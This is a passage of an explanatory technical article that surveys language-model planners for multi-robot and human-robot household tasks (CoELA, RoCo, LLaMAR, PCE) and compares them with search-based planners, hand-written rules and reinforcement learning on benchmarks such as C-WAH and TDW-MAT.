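# Large language models as planners for cooperative embodied tasks, compared with planning algorithms and learned policies

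## What it means to plan for a team of embodied agents

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body, that senses a space and acts in it. When several agents share a goal, such as clearing a kitchen or emptying a warehouse bay, they need a plan for who does what and when. Engineers have long used search algorithms and hand-written rules to make such plans, and later also used networks that learn by trial and error. Since 2022 they have also used large language models, which are networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. That text contains a lot about kitchens, so a language model can propose a plan for one without having practiced there, though the plan may not help a team.

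### Planners, skills and the two-layer design

A policy is any rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next, such as a lookup table or a neural network. A planner works out a course of action that leads from the present situation to a goal. Robotics researchers now use "planner" more loosely, and many systems query the planner only for the next high-level action, carry it out, and then query it again. Strictly speaking, a language model used this way is also a policy, but the literature calls it a planner.

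The high-level actions are skills, ready-made routines such as "go to the table" or "pick up the cup". *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot. Each SayCan skill has a policy that moves the robot, a short text label, and an estimate of the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state. The system had 551 skills for 17 objects.

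Skills allow a two-layer design, in which a planner in the upper layer picks a skill and a controller in the lower layer turns it into wheel and arm movements. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a simulated household benchmark, works this way, with a small library of skills that includes navigating, picking, placing, opening and closing. The lower layer can itself contain a planner. *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) uses language models to jointly choose a sub-task for each robot arm, checks that the arms can reach their targets without colliding, and then runs a conventional motion planner to find the trajectories.

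Systems separate high-level planning from low-level control partly because language models are effective at the first and poor at the second, as Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*. The split also saves time and money, since the system calls the model once per skill instead of once per movement. But it makes results harder to interpret. An episode may fail because the robot executed a good plan badly, and a simulator with flawless skills can make any planner look better than it would on a real robot.

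### The formal decision problem

The usual mathematical description is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication, or Dec-POMDP-Com. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. "Partially observable" means that an agent's sensors deliver only part of that state, and "decentralised" that each agent acts on its own information. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, set out a two-agent version; Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to household robots, with these ingredients:

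| Symbol | Plain meaning | In a household |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of agents | Two robots, or a robot and a person |
| *S* | Possible states of the world | Where every plate, door and agent is |
| *A*ᵢ | Actions open to agent *i*, including sending a message | Walk, grasp, put down, speak |
| Σᵢ | Messages agent *i* can send | "I'll take the bedroom" |
| *O*ᵢ | What agent *i* can observe: sensor readings and incoming messages | A camera view of one room |
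| *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | Probability that joint action *a* turns state *s* into *s*′ | A grasp that sometimes fails |
| *G* | The goal, as a set of sub-goals | Two plates on the dinner table |
| *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | Reward to the whole team, less the cost of its actions | Credit for each plate, minus time spent |
| γ | Discount factor, the weight on later rewards | A plate now counts for more than a plate later |
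| *h* | Horizon, the number of steps before time runs out | 250 steps |

A local policy maps one agent's history of observations and messages to its next action. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one for each agent, and solving the problem means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate this with two robots on a grid that must meet as soon as possible. Neither can observe the other, and a move sometimes leaves a robot where it was. Each local policy must assign a direction to every sequence of locations that its robot might have observed.

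Messages would make this easier, but they use bandwidth and require computation to compose. In the household version, they also take up time that an agent could spend carrying plates. If messages took no time or resources and conveyed everything, the agents could share their observations at every step, and the problem would reduce to one controller with a full view.

That reduction would greatly decrease the computation needed. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that the decentralised problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably need doubly exponential time. Their proof turns a puzzle known to be hard, covering a huge grid with tiles whose edges must match, into a task for two agents.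 Each agent observes one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The pair avoids a penalty whichever squares are chosen only if both policies encode the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

With |*A*| actions, |Ω| possible observations and *T* steps, a brute-force search must consider about |*A*| raised to the power |Ω|^*T* local policies for each agent. Two actions, two observations and ten steps already give 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. This is the worst case, and Goldman and Zilberstein also identify easy ones. If neither robot's movements or observations affect the other's, every action costs the same and there is a single meeting place, each robot need only take its own quickest route. Tasks in homes fall between these extremes, and practical planners use approximations.

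### One planner for the team, or one for each agent

In centralised planning, a single planner chooses actions for all the agents, while in decentralised planning each agent has its own planner. Chang and colleagues give their centralised planner complete information about the state of both agents, so no coordination between planners is needed. In their decentralised version, each language model has to reason about what the other agent is doing.

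A central planner doesn't have to guess what each agent will do, but the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the size of the team. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) tested up to ten robots in a simulated warehouse where each robot has six possible actions. Two such robots have at most 36 joint actions at each step, and ten have at most about 60 million. The study compared a single central model, a turn-taking dialogue among one model per robot, and two hybrids. In the best hybrid, a central model proposed actions and each robot's model could object to its own assignment. The central model kept up on the simpler tasks with small teams but fell behind as teams grew. The pure dialogue did worst because the models often repeated each other for many rounds before acting. On one box-moving task, the dialogue succeeded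 25% of the time and the best hybrid 82.5%, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025).

This result has two limitations. The experiment used June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with short context limits, and it counted any dialogue that exceeded the limit as a failure. It also gave every model full information about the environment, so it varied who makes decisions but not who can observe what. Results were mixed when robots had different information. Mandi and colleagues compared dialogue between robots with a central planner that received every robot's observations. The central planner did better at packing groceries (82% against 44% success), but dialogue did better at sorting cubes (93% against 70%), where the central planner made mistakes in trying to satisfy every robot's constraints at once.

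### Why a joint plan is harder than a single one

If three chores take 4, 3 and 3 minutes, one agent needs 10 minutes to do them all. Two agents need at least 6 minutes, with one doing the four-minute chore and the other doing both three-minute chores. They can't finish in 5 because no split of whole chores gives each agent 5 minutes of work.

Now suppose both agents start on the four-minute chore, and working together does not speed it up. If neither notices until it is finished, they take one remaining chore each and end at minute 7. If one notices after a minute and leaves, they still end at minute 7. Doubling up on a three-minute chore need not cause a delay, because an agent that switches to the four-minute chore within two minutes still finishes by minute 6. A half-minute conversation at the start would bring the total to 6.5 minutes, which saves time if the agents would otherwise have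 taken seven. A conversation of a minute and a half would bring the total to 7.5 minutes, longer than if they had not talked at all.

Other links between chores also affect how soon the team can finish. If one of the three-minute chores cannot begin until the four-minute one is done, or if those two chores need the same vacuum cleaner, the shortest possible time is 7 minutes. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sorts such links into four kinds: dividing up the work, respecting an order, sharing a tool that only one agent can use at a time, and handing objects over through an intermediate spot such as a table. Agents in a handover need to work at matching speeds, since a fast supplier overfills the table and a slow one leaves its partner waiting.

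In each of these links, one agent's action changes the value of another agent's action. Let *F*(*u*, *s*) stand for how feasible, useful or costly skill *u* is in state *s*, and let Δ(*s*, *u*′) be the state after a partner has carried out skill *u*′. A task is "coordination-coupled" if *F*(*u*, *s*) ≠ *F*(*u*, Δ(*s*, *u*′)) for some pair of agents and skills. For example, a plan to put the plates away that works for an agent alone can become useless if a partner puts them away first.

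Without messages, an agent has to infer its partner's intentions from movements, and several intentions can produce the same movement. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, treat this as a problem in probability. Two cooks facing two sub-tasks, chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce, have four possible allocations: two in which they split the work and two in which they share a sub-task. Their method begins with a prior probability for each allocation, which rules out anything that cannot start yet and favours what will finish soon. After each step it multiplies that probability by how well the observed movements fit the allocation:

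P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × ∏ P(actions at step *t* | state at step *t*, allocation)

Each agent then acts on the most probable allocation of tasks. When one agent steps towards the tomato, its partner assigns a higher probability to that agent chopping it, and goes to the lettuce.

Pairs of agents using this method finished their recipes in 35 steps on average, compared with 71 for pairs in which each agent did whatever it could finish soonest. Most of the gain came from the prior, since agents that never updated their probabilities needed only 38 steps, while agents that updated from a flat prior needed 50. But the two agents in each pair were identical copies, so each agent's first guess about its partner was usually good. There is less reason to expect good first guesses about a human partner.

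### Three families of method

**Search and symbolic planning.** A symbolic planner needs a formal model in advance, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the types of object, the relations between them and the actions, each with its preconditions and effects. Another lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In an example from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the planner searches for a sequence of actions by which a truck can take a package from Paris to London. Such an algorithm can guarantee that every plan it returns is valid, and some also guarantee to find a plan whenever one exists. But the model is difficult to obtain, and to keep correct in a home where people move things about. Search can also plan for a partner. A coupled planner computes the best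 joint plan for both agents, carries out the first action, observes what the partner did and plans again. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used this method in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where the computation was feasible on only two of the five kitchens. Hand-written planners also belong in this category, since they follow a programmer's rules to choose sub-tasks and use search to find the route.

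**Reinforcement learning** trains a policy by repeatedly letting it act in a simulator and adjusting it according to the reward it receives. This takes a simulator, a reward and a very large number of training episodes, but no plan in advance. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, ran 4,096 simulated kitchens in parallel at about 30,000 frames a second. Training for teamwork also requires a partner, and the easiest one to supply is a copy of the policy itself. This method, called self-play, has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as Go.

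A policy trained through self-play assumes that the other player will make the best reply. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show why this assumption is riskier in cooperation than in competition. In the competitive tree, the policy expects 3 points and gets 7 if its opponent blunders. In the cooperative tree, it expects 8 points and gets 1 if its partner blunders. Self-play also produces private conventions. Agents trained together on the card game Hanabi came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes the effect on play with people. When they put plates on several counters, trained agents stood still in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

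Research on zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner never met in training, varies the training partners, the kitchens or both. Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both, and their agent scored higher than the five other trained agents in a trial with 73 people in kitchens it had never encountered. Failure with unfamiliar partners is therefore a weakness of plain self-play more than of learned policies in general. Many such studies first test with a human proxy, a program trained on recorded human play, because recruiting people is slow and expensive.

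A language model needs a text description of the situation and a list of skills. Someone also has to supply code that turns observations into text and the model's answer into a robot command. Mandi and colleagues wrote those functions by hand for their systems. The model doesn't need a formal model of the home or episodes of practice. It accepts instructions in ordinary language and can send messages that a human partner understands. However, there is no guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a valid plan when one exists.

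Corrêa and colleagues show that language models can now plan, which researchers had for years said they could not do at all. They gave models and conventional planners the same 360 new PDDL tasks and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner in the test. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The models used far more time and energy than the conventional planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds. The tasks also came with a complete and correct description and involved no independent partner. So when a recent model does badly in a team, a general inability to plan is a weaker explanation than it was in 2023, and what the model could observe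 and whom it was working with deserve more attention.

### How studies measure a team

Success rate is the share of episodes in which the team meets every goal condition. Percent complete is the share of goal conditions met, so a team that finishes two of three chores scores 67%, but the episode counts as a failure in the success rate. Chang and colleagues report both because their tasks are long and teams often finish only part of one. Carrying tasks use a measure similar to percent complete called transport rate, which is the fraction of target objects that reach the goal before time runs out.

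The number of steps to finish measures speed. Some studies, including *RoCo*, average it over successful episodes only, which makes a planner that succeeds only on easy tasks look fast. *CoCoBench* instead divides the finishing time of a reference schedule by the actual finishing time, so a pair that finishes the three chores in 7 minutes, against a reference of 6, scores 6/7, or 0.86. Studies built on Overcooked usually report total reward. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, each delivered soup earns 20 points.

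Percentage gains depend on how they are calculated. Zhang and colleagues define efficiency improvement as the difference between two results divided by the larger one. By this definition, a fall from 100 steps to 60 is a 40% improvement, and a rise in transport rate from 0.5 to 0.7 is a 29% improvement. The more common calculation, which divides by the starting value, would give 40% for both.

### From single plans to cooperating agents, 2022 to 2023

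In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested whether a language model could break a chore such as "make breakfast" into steps without further training. They gave GPT-3 one worked example and the name of a new chore. Human judges rated 78% of its plans correct, compared with 70% of plans that people had written in the more restrictive format of the household simulator VirtualHome. But only 8% of GPT-3's plans could run in the simulator. Some plans used object names that the simulator did not recognise, and others left out a necessary action, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

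To address this, the researchers replaced each proposed step with the most similar of the simulator's 47,522 allowed steps, and gave the model that replacement before it wrote the next step. They also chose a worked example similar to the new chore. The share of plans that could run rose to 73%, but the share judged correct fell to 66%. The model never received information about the actual room, so it could not detect whether the milk was already on the table.

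SayCan, a few months later, took the robot's surroundings into account. It scored every skill by multiplying two probabilities, the language model's estimate that the skill was a useful next step and the skill's value function's estimate that it would succeed from where the robot stood. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring skill.

Both systems planned for one agent. In 2023 researchers began using language models to plan for several. *RoCo* did this for robot arms, and *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* did it for teams of warehouse robots. The same year Zhang and colleagues presented CoELA, an agent that uses a language model to plan and communicate. It works from its own camera images, and each message it sends takes time. They tested it against a search-based planner, a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

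## How a language model is made to choose joint actions

To use a language model as a planner, engineers write a program that prepares the model's input and acts on its replies. The systems in this field differ mostly in that program.

### One decision cycle

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for two agents in PARTNR, a simulated robot and a simulated person, each with its own language model. The loop starts with the simulator listing the objects in the agent's field of view, with their positions and states. A physical robot would need a detector for this step. The program stores this information in a world graph, whose nodes are rooms, furniture, objects and agents and whose links are relations such as "cup_1 is on table_2".

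The agent combines its old graph *g* with what it sees now, *p*, to get a new graph *U*(*g*, *p*). *U* adds each new object and moves each known object in view to where the agent now sees it. Objects out of view stay where they were in the graph. So if a partner carries cup_1 to the kitchen while the agent is in the bedroom, the agent's graph still has the cup on table_2, and the agent may walk back there to fetch it.

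The program then writes a prompt from the graph, the goal and the history. Here is an invented one for Ana, a robot that is clearing a table with another robot, Ben:

```
You are Ana. You and Ben want to clear the dining table quickly.
You can carry one object at a time. Sending a message takes one step.
```

GOAL: plate_1, plate_2 and cup_1 in the sink, tray_1 on the shelf.
STATE: You are in the dining room, holding nothing. plate_2, cup_1
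and tray_1 are on the table. Ben left for the kitchen with plate_1.
YOUR RECENT ACTIONS: go to dining room
LAST MESSAGE FROM BEN: "I'll take the plates."

AVAILABLE ACTIONS
A. send message: "I'll take the cup and the tray."
B. pick up plate_2
C. pick up cup_1
D. pick up tray_1
E. go to kitchen

Give a short reason, then the letter of one action.
```

The model might reply:

> Ben is taking the plates, so I should leave plate_2 for him. That leaves the cup and the tray for me, and he can probably work that out without a message. C

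The program finds the letter, looks up the action and starts a routine that moves Ana to the cup and grasps it. One such skill usually spans many simulator steps. When it ends or fails, the program adds the outcome to the history and the cycle begins again. At cycle *k*, the model receives the history *H*ₖ₋₁ and a new observation *o*ₖ, and returns its reasoning *R*ₖ and an action *a*ₖ. The next history concatenates all four: *H*ₖ = *H*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ *o*ₖ ⊕ *R*ₖ ⊕ *a*ₖ. The episode ends when both agents declare that they are done, or when they run out of steps or model calls.

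Ben's model runs the same loop on Ben's own graph. The two models rarely choose at the same moment because skills take different lengths of time. The joint action is the combination of their separate choices, so two agents can end up walking towards the same cup. A central planner avoids this by putting the whole team in one prompt. In *CoCoBench*, the central planner's prompt shows every agent's camera view side by side, and the model is asked for the best next action for one agent, which it gives as a number from a menu.

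Adding to the prompt doesn't always help. When Szlatincsán and colleagues had each model predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, success fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information.

### Drafting a message before deciding to send it

CoELA divides this cycle among five modules. Zhang and colleagues describe how each works in a task where two agents carry objects through a simulated house:

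- **Perception.** A neural network outlines the objects in a colour image, and a depth image gives the distance to each pixel. From these the program builds a map of the floor in squares 12.5 centimetres wide.
- **Memory.** The agent stores the map, the progress of the task and the last known state of its partner. It also keeps its most recent actions and messages, and the code for carrying out skills.
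- **Communication.** The language model drafts a message from the goal, the state and the history.
- **Planning.** The program lists the high-level actions that are possible now, including sending the draft, and the model picks one.
- **Execution.** A* search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, works out the route, and fixed rules handle grasping and putting down.

Drafting the message before planning matters because whether a message is worth the time it takes depends on its content. The location of the last missing plate, for example, is worth more than "I'm still looking". If the list only had an entry for "send a message", the model would have to judge a message it had not yet written. With the draft on the list, it can compare that message with another action, such as opening a particular cupboard.

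In one published prompt, an agent called Alice has 14 options. The model could send a drafted message asking her partner Bob to put down an apple and search the bedroom, but it chooses to check a kitchen cabinet instead. In another episode, Bob has just found the last object the pair needs. He picks it up without reporting it because Alice would have nothing left to do by the time she read the message.

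This design adds a model call to every cycle, even when the agent sends nothing. It is not clear that the messages justify the extra call when both partners are programs. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of CoELA one at a time on C-WAH, a set of ten household episodes. The agents needed nearly twice as many steps without memory, and they struggled to finish any task when the execution module was removed and the model had to control every small movement. But switching off messages between two CoELA agents caused no significant slowdown, though messages mattered more with human partners.

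Another way to reduce the overhead of messages is to shorten them. The agents in *GenCoord* (2026) exchange compact sequences of skills, in which the sender commits to its own work and proposes what its partner should do next. This reduced both communication and computation with a small model of 0.8 billion parameters running locally.

### Reasoning before acting, and ruling out impossible actions

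The request for "a short reason" in Ana's prompt comes from a method called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) enlarges the set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is everything the model can write. A piece of writing from *L*, called a thought, changes the text that the model reads before its next choice but not the room. A thought might split the goal into parts, list the parts that are finished, or give a likely place for a lamp, such as a desk.

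The ReAct paper tested its method on ALFWorld, a household game played entirely in text, using 134 games that the model had not seen. PaLM-540B received two worked examples for each type of task. Across six choices of examples, ReAct succeeded in 57% of games on average and 71% at best. With the thoughts deleted from the examples, the best run reached 45%, and the model often failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of where things were. BUTLER, a policy trained by imitation on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, reached 37%.

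*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. In its experiments, also on ALFWorld, the benefit appeared when engineers supplied examples closely matched to the problem, which is impractical when problems vary a lot. Many current planners use the ReAct format without examples, so the 2022 gain may not carry over to them.

A well-reasoned reply is still useless if the robot cannot carry it out. One remedy is constrained decoding, which Chang and colleagues use for all their language model planners. A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that cannot continue a permitted action to zero and rescales the rest. If *V* is the set of tokens still permitted, then for each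 token *w* in *V*:

P′(*w*) = P(*w*) / Σ P(*v*), summed over all *v* in *V*

Suppose the model has written "PickObject" and must now name an object. It gives a probability of 70% to a tray that nobody has observed, 20% to plate_2 and 10% to cup_1. The constraint excludes the tray, which raises the plate's probability to two thirds and the cup's to one third. The resulting action is valid and uses an object that the agent has observed. Chang and colleagues report that the method greatly reduces invented objects and malformed commands. However, it can also hide a mistake, as in this example, where the agent picks up a plate although the model's plan depended on a tray.

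Other systems restrict the model's reply in different ways. *RoboTalk* (2026) treats both movements and messages as tool calls, in which the model names a function and its arguments, and the program runs the function and returns the result. A numbered or lettered menu is simpler. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) reports that merely showing the model a list of valid actions changed success rates by about 10–20% on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, another text-based simulation.

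### Letting robots discuss a plan, then checking it

RoCo, from Mandi and colleagues, adds a conversation between the robots, followed by a series of geometric checks on the plan they agree on. Each robot arm has its own prompt, which contains the task, the history, that arm's abilities and observations, and the reasons any earlier plan failed. The arms take turns responding, and each response ends by either passing the discussion on or proposing a final plan for all the arms. No arm may propose a final plan until every arm has responded at least once.

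The program then checks the plan in a fixed order:

1. Does the text have the right format?
2. Does each action obey the rules of the task and the limits of the arm?
3. Can each arm bend its joints so as to reach its target?
4. Would the arms collide with anything in those positions?
5. If the plan includes a path through space, is every point on it reachable and free of collisions, and are the points evenly spaced?

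If a check fails, the program adds the reason to every arm's prompt and the discussion restarts. After too many failures, the round ends without the arms moving. If the plan passes, the motion planner grows a tree of randomly sampled positions for all the arms together until a collision-free path links the start to the target.

Mandi and colleagues tested RoCo with GPT-4 on six simulated tabletop tasks, running each 20 times. The baseline was the central planner described earlier, which also used GPT-4. They also tested RoCo without either the record of past rounds or the error messages. When they removed the error messages, they doubled the episode length to compensate.

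| Task | Central planner | Dialogue (RoCo) | Dialogue, no past rounds | Dialogue, no error messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack groceries | 82% | 44% | 48% | 35% |
| Arrange cabinet | 90% | 75% | 100% | 70% |
| Sweep floor | 100% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Make sandwich | 96% | 80% | 33% | 35% |
| Sort cubes | 70% | 93% | 73% | 53% |
| Move rope | 50% | 65% | 65% | 45% |
| Average | 81% | 75% | 53% | 56% |

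RoCo's dialogue did worse than the central planner on four of the six tasks, but with 20 runs each, only the gap on groceries is well outside the margin of error. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that the central planner differs from RoCo in what it can observe as well as in how it decides, so the result does not isolate the effect of dialogue. The other two columns are more informative about RoCo itself, and show that error messages from ordinary geometry code raised the average by about 20 percentage points.

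Discussion can also spread an error. In one run, an arm wrongly announced that the task was complete, and the others agreed and waited for several rounds instead of finishing it.

The models could also suggest paths for the arms. These suggestions made motion planning much faster when an arm was putting something down, where collisions are more likely, but gave no clear benefit when it was picking something up. In a separate test on small three-dimensional grids, GPT-4 had up to five attempts per run and found collision-free paths for several agents in 87% of 30 runs. It did worse on larger grids with more obstacles.

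The physical trials used one robot arm and one person. The person moved blocks from cups to the table, and the arm moved them from the table to a wooden bin. The person and the language model discussed each step through typed text. When the person corrected the system's mistakes, the pair succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with randomly placed blocks and 8 of 10 with a prescribed order. When the person let mistakes pass, they succeeded in 7 and 6 runs, respectively. Most failures began when the object detector misidentified or missed blocks. The arm also followed each trajectory without checks along the way, so the language model could not detect a slip during the movement.

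### Recovering from failed actions

RoCo runs its checks before the arms move. In 2024, Nayak, Morrison Orozco and colleagues presented LLaMAR in *Long-Horizon Planning for Multi-Agent Robots in Partially Observable Environments*. LLaMAR concentrates on what happens after the agents act. It is a central planner that pools all the agents' observations and calls a model in four roles at every step.

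Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have to put the groceries in the fridge. The planner role lists sub-tasks, such as moving the tomato to the fridge and moving the lettuce there. The actor role assigns an action to each agent, with Alice picking up the tomato and Bob walking to the lettuce. Alice's grasp fails. The corrector role infers from the new images that she was too far away and suggests that she move closer. The verifier role decides whether any sub-task is now complete. Only the actor issues commands, so the correction takes effect when the actor receives it in the next step.

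Nayak and colleagues also built a benchmark called MAP-THOR, with 45 household tasks in five floor plans each. The instructions range from exact ("put bread, lettuce, and a tomato in the fridge") to vague, such as clearing the floor by putting things where they belong. A team has 30 high-level steps. With two agents and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the success rates were:

| Method | Success rate | Sub-tasks completed |
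|---|---|---|
| LLaMAR | 66% | 91% |
| ReAct | 34% | 72% |
| Action only | 33% | 67% |
| CoELA | 25% | 46% |
| Reasoning step by step, then acting | 14% | 59% |
| SMART-LLM | 11% | 23% |

The gap of 32 percentage points between LLaMAR and ReAct is large, but Nayak and colleagues had adapted the rival systems to their own conditions. Their ReAct prompt asked for the reasoning after the action, so the reasoning could not inform the action. They also removed the check that normally strips impossible actions from CoELA's list, which left the model with a very long list to choose from. SMART-LLM, which writes a complete plan as code before any agent moves, normally has a full description of the environment, but here it had only what the agents could see. It scored 11%, whereas according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* it reached 71% on complex tasks in its original tests. The tasks were different,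 but the drop suggests that a plan written in advance can depend heavily on complete information.

Removing roles from LLaMAR gives a cleaner comparison. The actor alone succeeded 33% of the time. Adding the planner and verifier raised this to 45%, and then adding the corrector raised it to 66%, so most of the gain came from the corrector's diagnosis of failed actions. Without the corrector, the actor tended to repeat an action that had just failed. The simulator still helped by indicating whether each action had worked, though not why.

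LLaMAR's success rate rose from 37% with one agent to 62% with two and 70% with three, then fell to 62% with five. Nayak and colleagues attribute the fall to crowded rooms. In a more spacious search-and-rescue simulation, the success rate kept rising, from 28% with one agent to 74% with five. LLaMAR's main drawback is that it makes four model calls at every step.

### Scoring the model's unstated assumptions

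A model's reply often depends on a guess. A proposal to search the bathroom cabinet, for example, assumes that something useful might be there, and the model rarely compares that guess with the guesses behind the other options. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents PCE (planner, composer and evaluator), a system designed to make these guesses explicit.

The planner is an ordinary prompt that asks for an action and the reasoning behind it. The composer extracts the assumptions from that reasoning and arranges them in a tree with up to three levels. Each branching point is an assumption that may be true or false, and each path ends in an action. The composer can add assumptions of its own, for example that the partner already knows where the object is, in which case the best action may be to ask. The evaluator then scores each path:

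*U* = *L* × *G* − λ*C*

Here *L* is the likelihood that the assumptions on the path are true, *G* is how much the action would advance the goal if they are, and *C* is the action's cost, based on walking distance or message length. A language model estimates *L* and *G*. The constant λ, which is 1 by default, sets the weight of *C*.

Suppose that Ana is missing a second cup. She thinks it is in the living room with likelihood 0.6. Finding it there would be worth 0.8, and the walk carries a penalty of 0.3, so that path scores 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.18. On another path, with likelihood 0.3, the cup is elsewhere and Ben knows where. Asking him would be worth 0.7 and carries a penalty of 0.1, so this path scores 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.11. Ana walks to the living room because that path scores higher. If the room were further away and the penalty were 0.5, that path would score −0.02 and she would ask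 Ben. CoELA leaves this trade-off to the model's judgement when it chooses from the menu, whereas PCE calculates a score for each path.

A weakness of the formula is that it scores each path separately, although several paths can end in the same action. Suppose that searching the kitchen is the right action in two scenarios, with likelihoods of 0.35 and 0.25, and searching the bedroom is right in a third, with a likelihood of 0.4. If gains and costs are equal, the formula selects the bedroom, even though the kitchen is the better choice 60% of the time. Adding up the expected gains of all paths that end in the same action would avoid this.

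Seo and colleagues compared PCE with four other language model systems on the ten C-WAH episodes and on 24 episodes of TDW-MAT, in which a pair has to transport ten objects. REVECA, the strongest rival in most of the tests, checks its plans by asking the partner for relevant information. CaPo has the agents debate a shared plan, and CoTS searches through several possible plans using their messages. With GPT-4o mini, the results were:

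| System | C-WAH: steps to finish | C-WAH: messages | TDW-MAT: objects delivered | TDW-MAT: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 42.8 | 1.7 | 87.5% | 3.6 |
| REVECA | 46.8 | 6.0 | 81.3% | 43.8 |
| CoELA | 60.4 | 9.9 | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| CaPo | 60.8 | 8.7 | 73.3% | 70.8 |
| CoTS | 64.0 | 10.2 | 75.0% | 108.9 |

PCE needed 29% fewer steps than CoELA on C-WAH but only 9% fewer than REVECA. It also beat the best rival by 5% and 8% with two open-weight models. A lead of about four steps over ten episodes is modest, but PCE led with every model and on both benchmarks, which makes the result more convincing. Sending fewer messages did not always reduce computation. On TDW-MAT with GPT-4o mini, PCE used about 198,000 tokens per episode, compared with about 113,000 for CoELA.

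The tree and the scoring each helped a little. On C-WAH, PCE took 46.8 steps without the composer and 47.3 without the evaluator. All the models tested were fairly small. PCE still outperformed its planner alone when Seo and colleagues tried larger versions of one model, up to 27 billion parameters, and longer reasoning in another. They did not test PCE with a frontier model, which might weigh such assumptions well enough without a tree.

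### How much the surrounding program solves

In Ana's prompt, the program had already recognised the objects, remembered where Ben went, left out the actions that were impossible and written down the rule about carrying one thing at a time. After the reply, it found the route and closed the gripper. The model's contribution was one letter out of five. That letter can still decide whether the team duplicates work, but it is a much smaller problem than clearing a table. The published systems divide the work in a similar way:

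| System | What the program handles | What the language model handles |
|---|---|---|
| CoELA | Map, memory, list of possible actions, routes | Wording a message, choosing from the list |
| RoCo | Object positions, reach and collision checks, arm trajectories | Discussion, one sub-task per arm, optional paths |
| LLaMAR | Movement, matching replies to allowed actions, signalling whether an action worked | Sub-tasks, an action for each agent, explaining failures, judging completion |
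| PCE | Memory, list of possible actions, routes | Assumptions, tree, likelihoods and gains |

Simulators often supply information that no program on a real robot could. In *CoCoBench*, the central planner's prompt includes live progress towards the goal, taken from the simulator, with an instruction to trust it over the model's own record of its actions. Szlatincsán and colleagues read what each agent sees, and what its partner is doing, directly from the simulator. They do this so that errors in perception cannot obscure errors in coordination, but it also means that their agents never misidentify objects.

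Information about the robots also matters. EMOS, another system that *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* covers, calculates each robot's physical abilities from its design files and gives the figures to the planner. Using the same language model, it succeeded in 38% of 519 simulated episodes with the figures and 24% without them.

Comparing a language model with another kind of planner therefore means comparing two whole systems. Zhang and colleagues tested CoELA against a rule-based planner that also uses A* to find routes, so route-finding alone cannot explain a difference between them. A learned policy that has to produce every movement itself does not use A*, which may be part of why it does worse than a language model planner.

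## Comparisons with search-based and hand-written planners

### CoELA against search and rules

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested CoELA, the modular agent from the previous section, in two simulated households, using GPT-4 to generate its plans and messages. In each household, they compared it with a planner that had done well in an earlier public challenge.

In C-WAH, a pair of agents has 250 steps to meet three to five sub-goals, such as putting forks in the dishwasher. The baseline is a search-based planner that picks a sub-goal by Monte Carlo tree search, then works backwards from it to find the necessary actions. The tree search simulates many possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. The planner also infers what its partner is trying to do and adjusts its own choice.

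In TDW-MAT, two agents have 3,000 frames to carry ten objects to a bed, using containers that hold three objects each. The baseline planner uses hand-written rules to choose between exploring, picking up an object, picking up a container and delivering. When it explores, it heads for a random point in an unexplored area.

| Team | C-WAH, symbolic observation | C-WAH, camera images | TDW-MAT, oracle perception | TDW-MAT, own perception |
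|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conventional planner | 111 steps | 141 steps | 0.50 delivered | 0.43 delivered |
| Two conventional planners | 75 | 103 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
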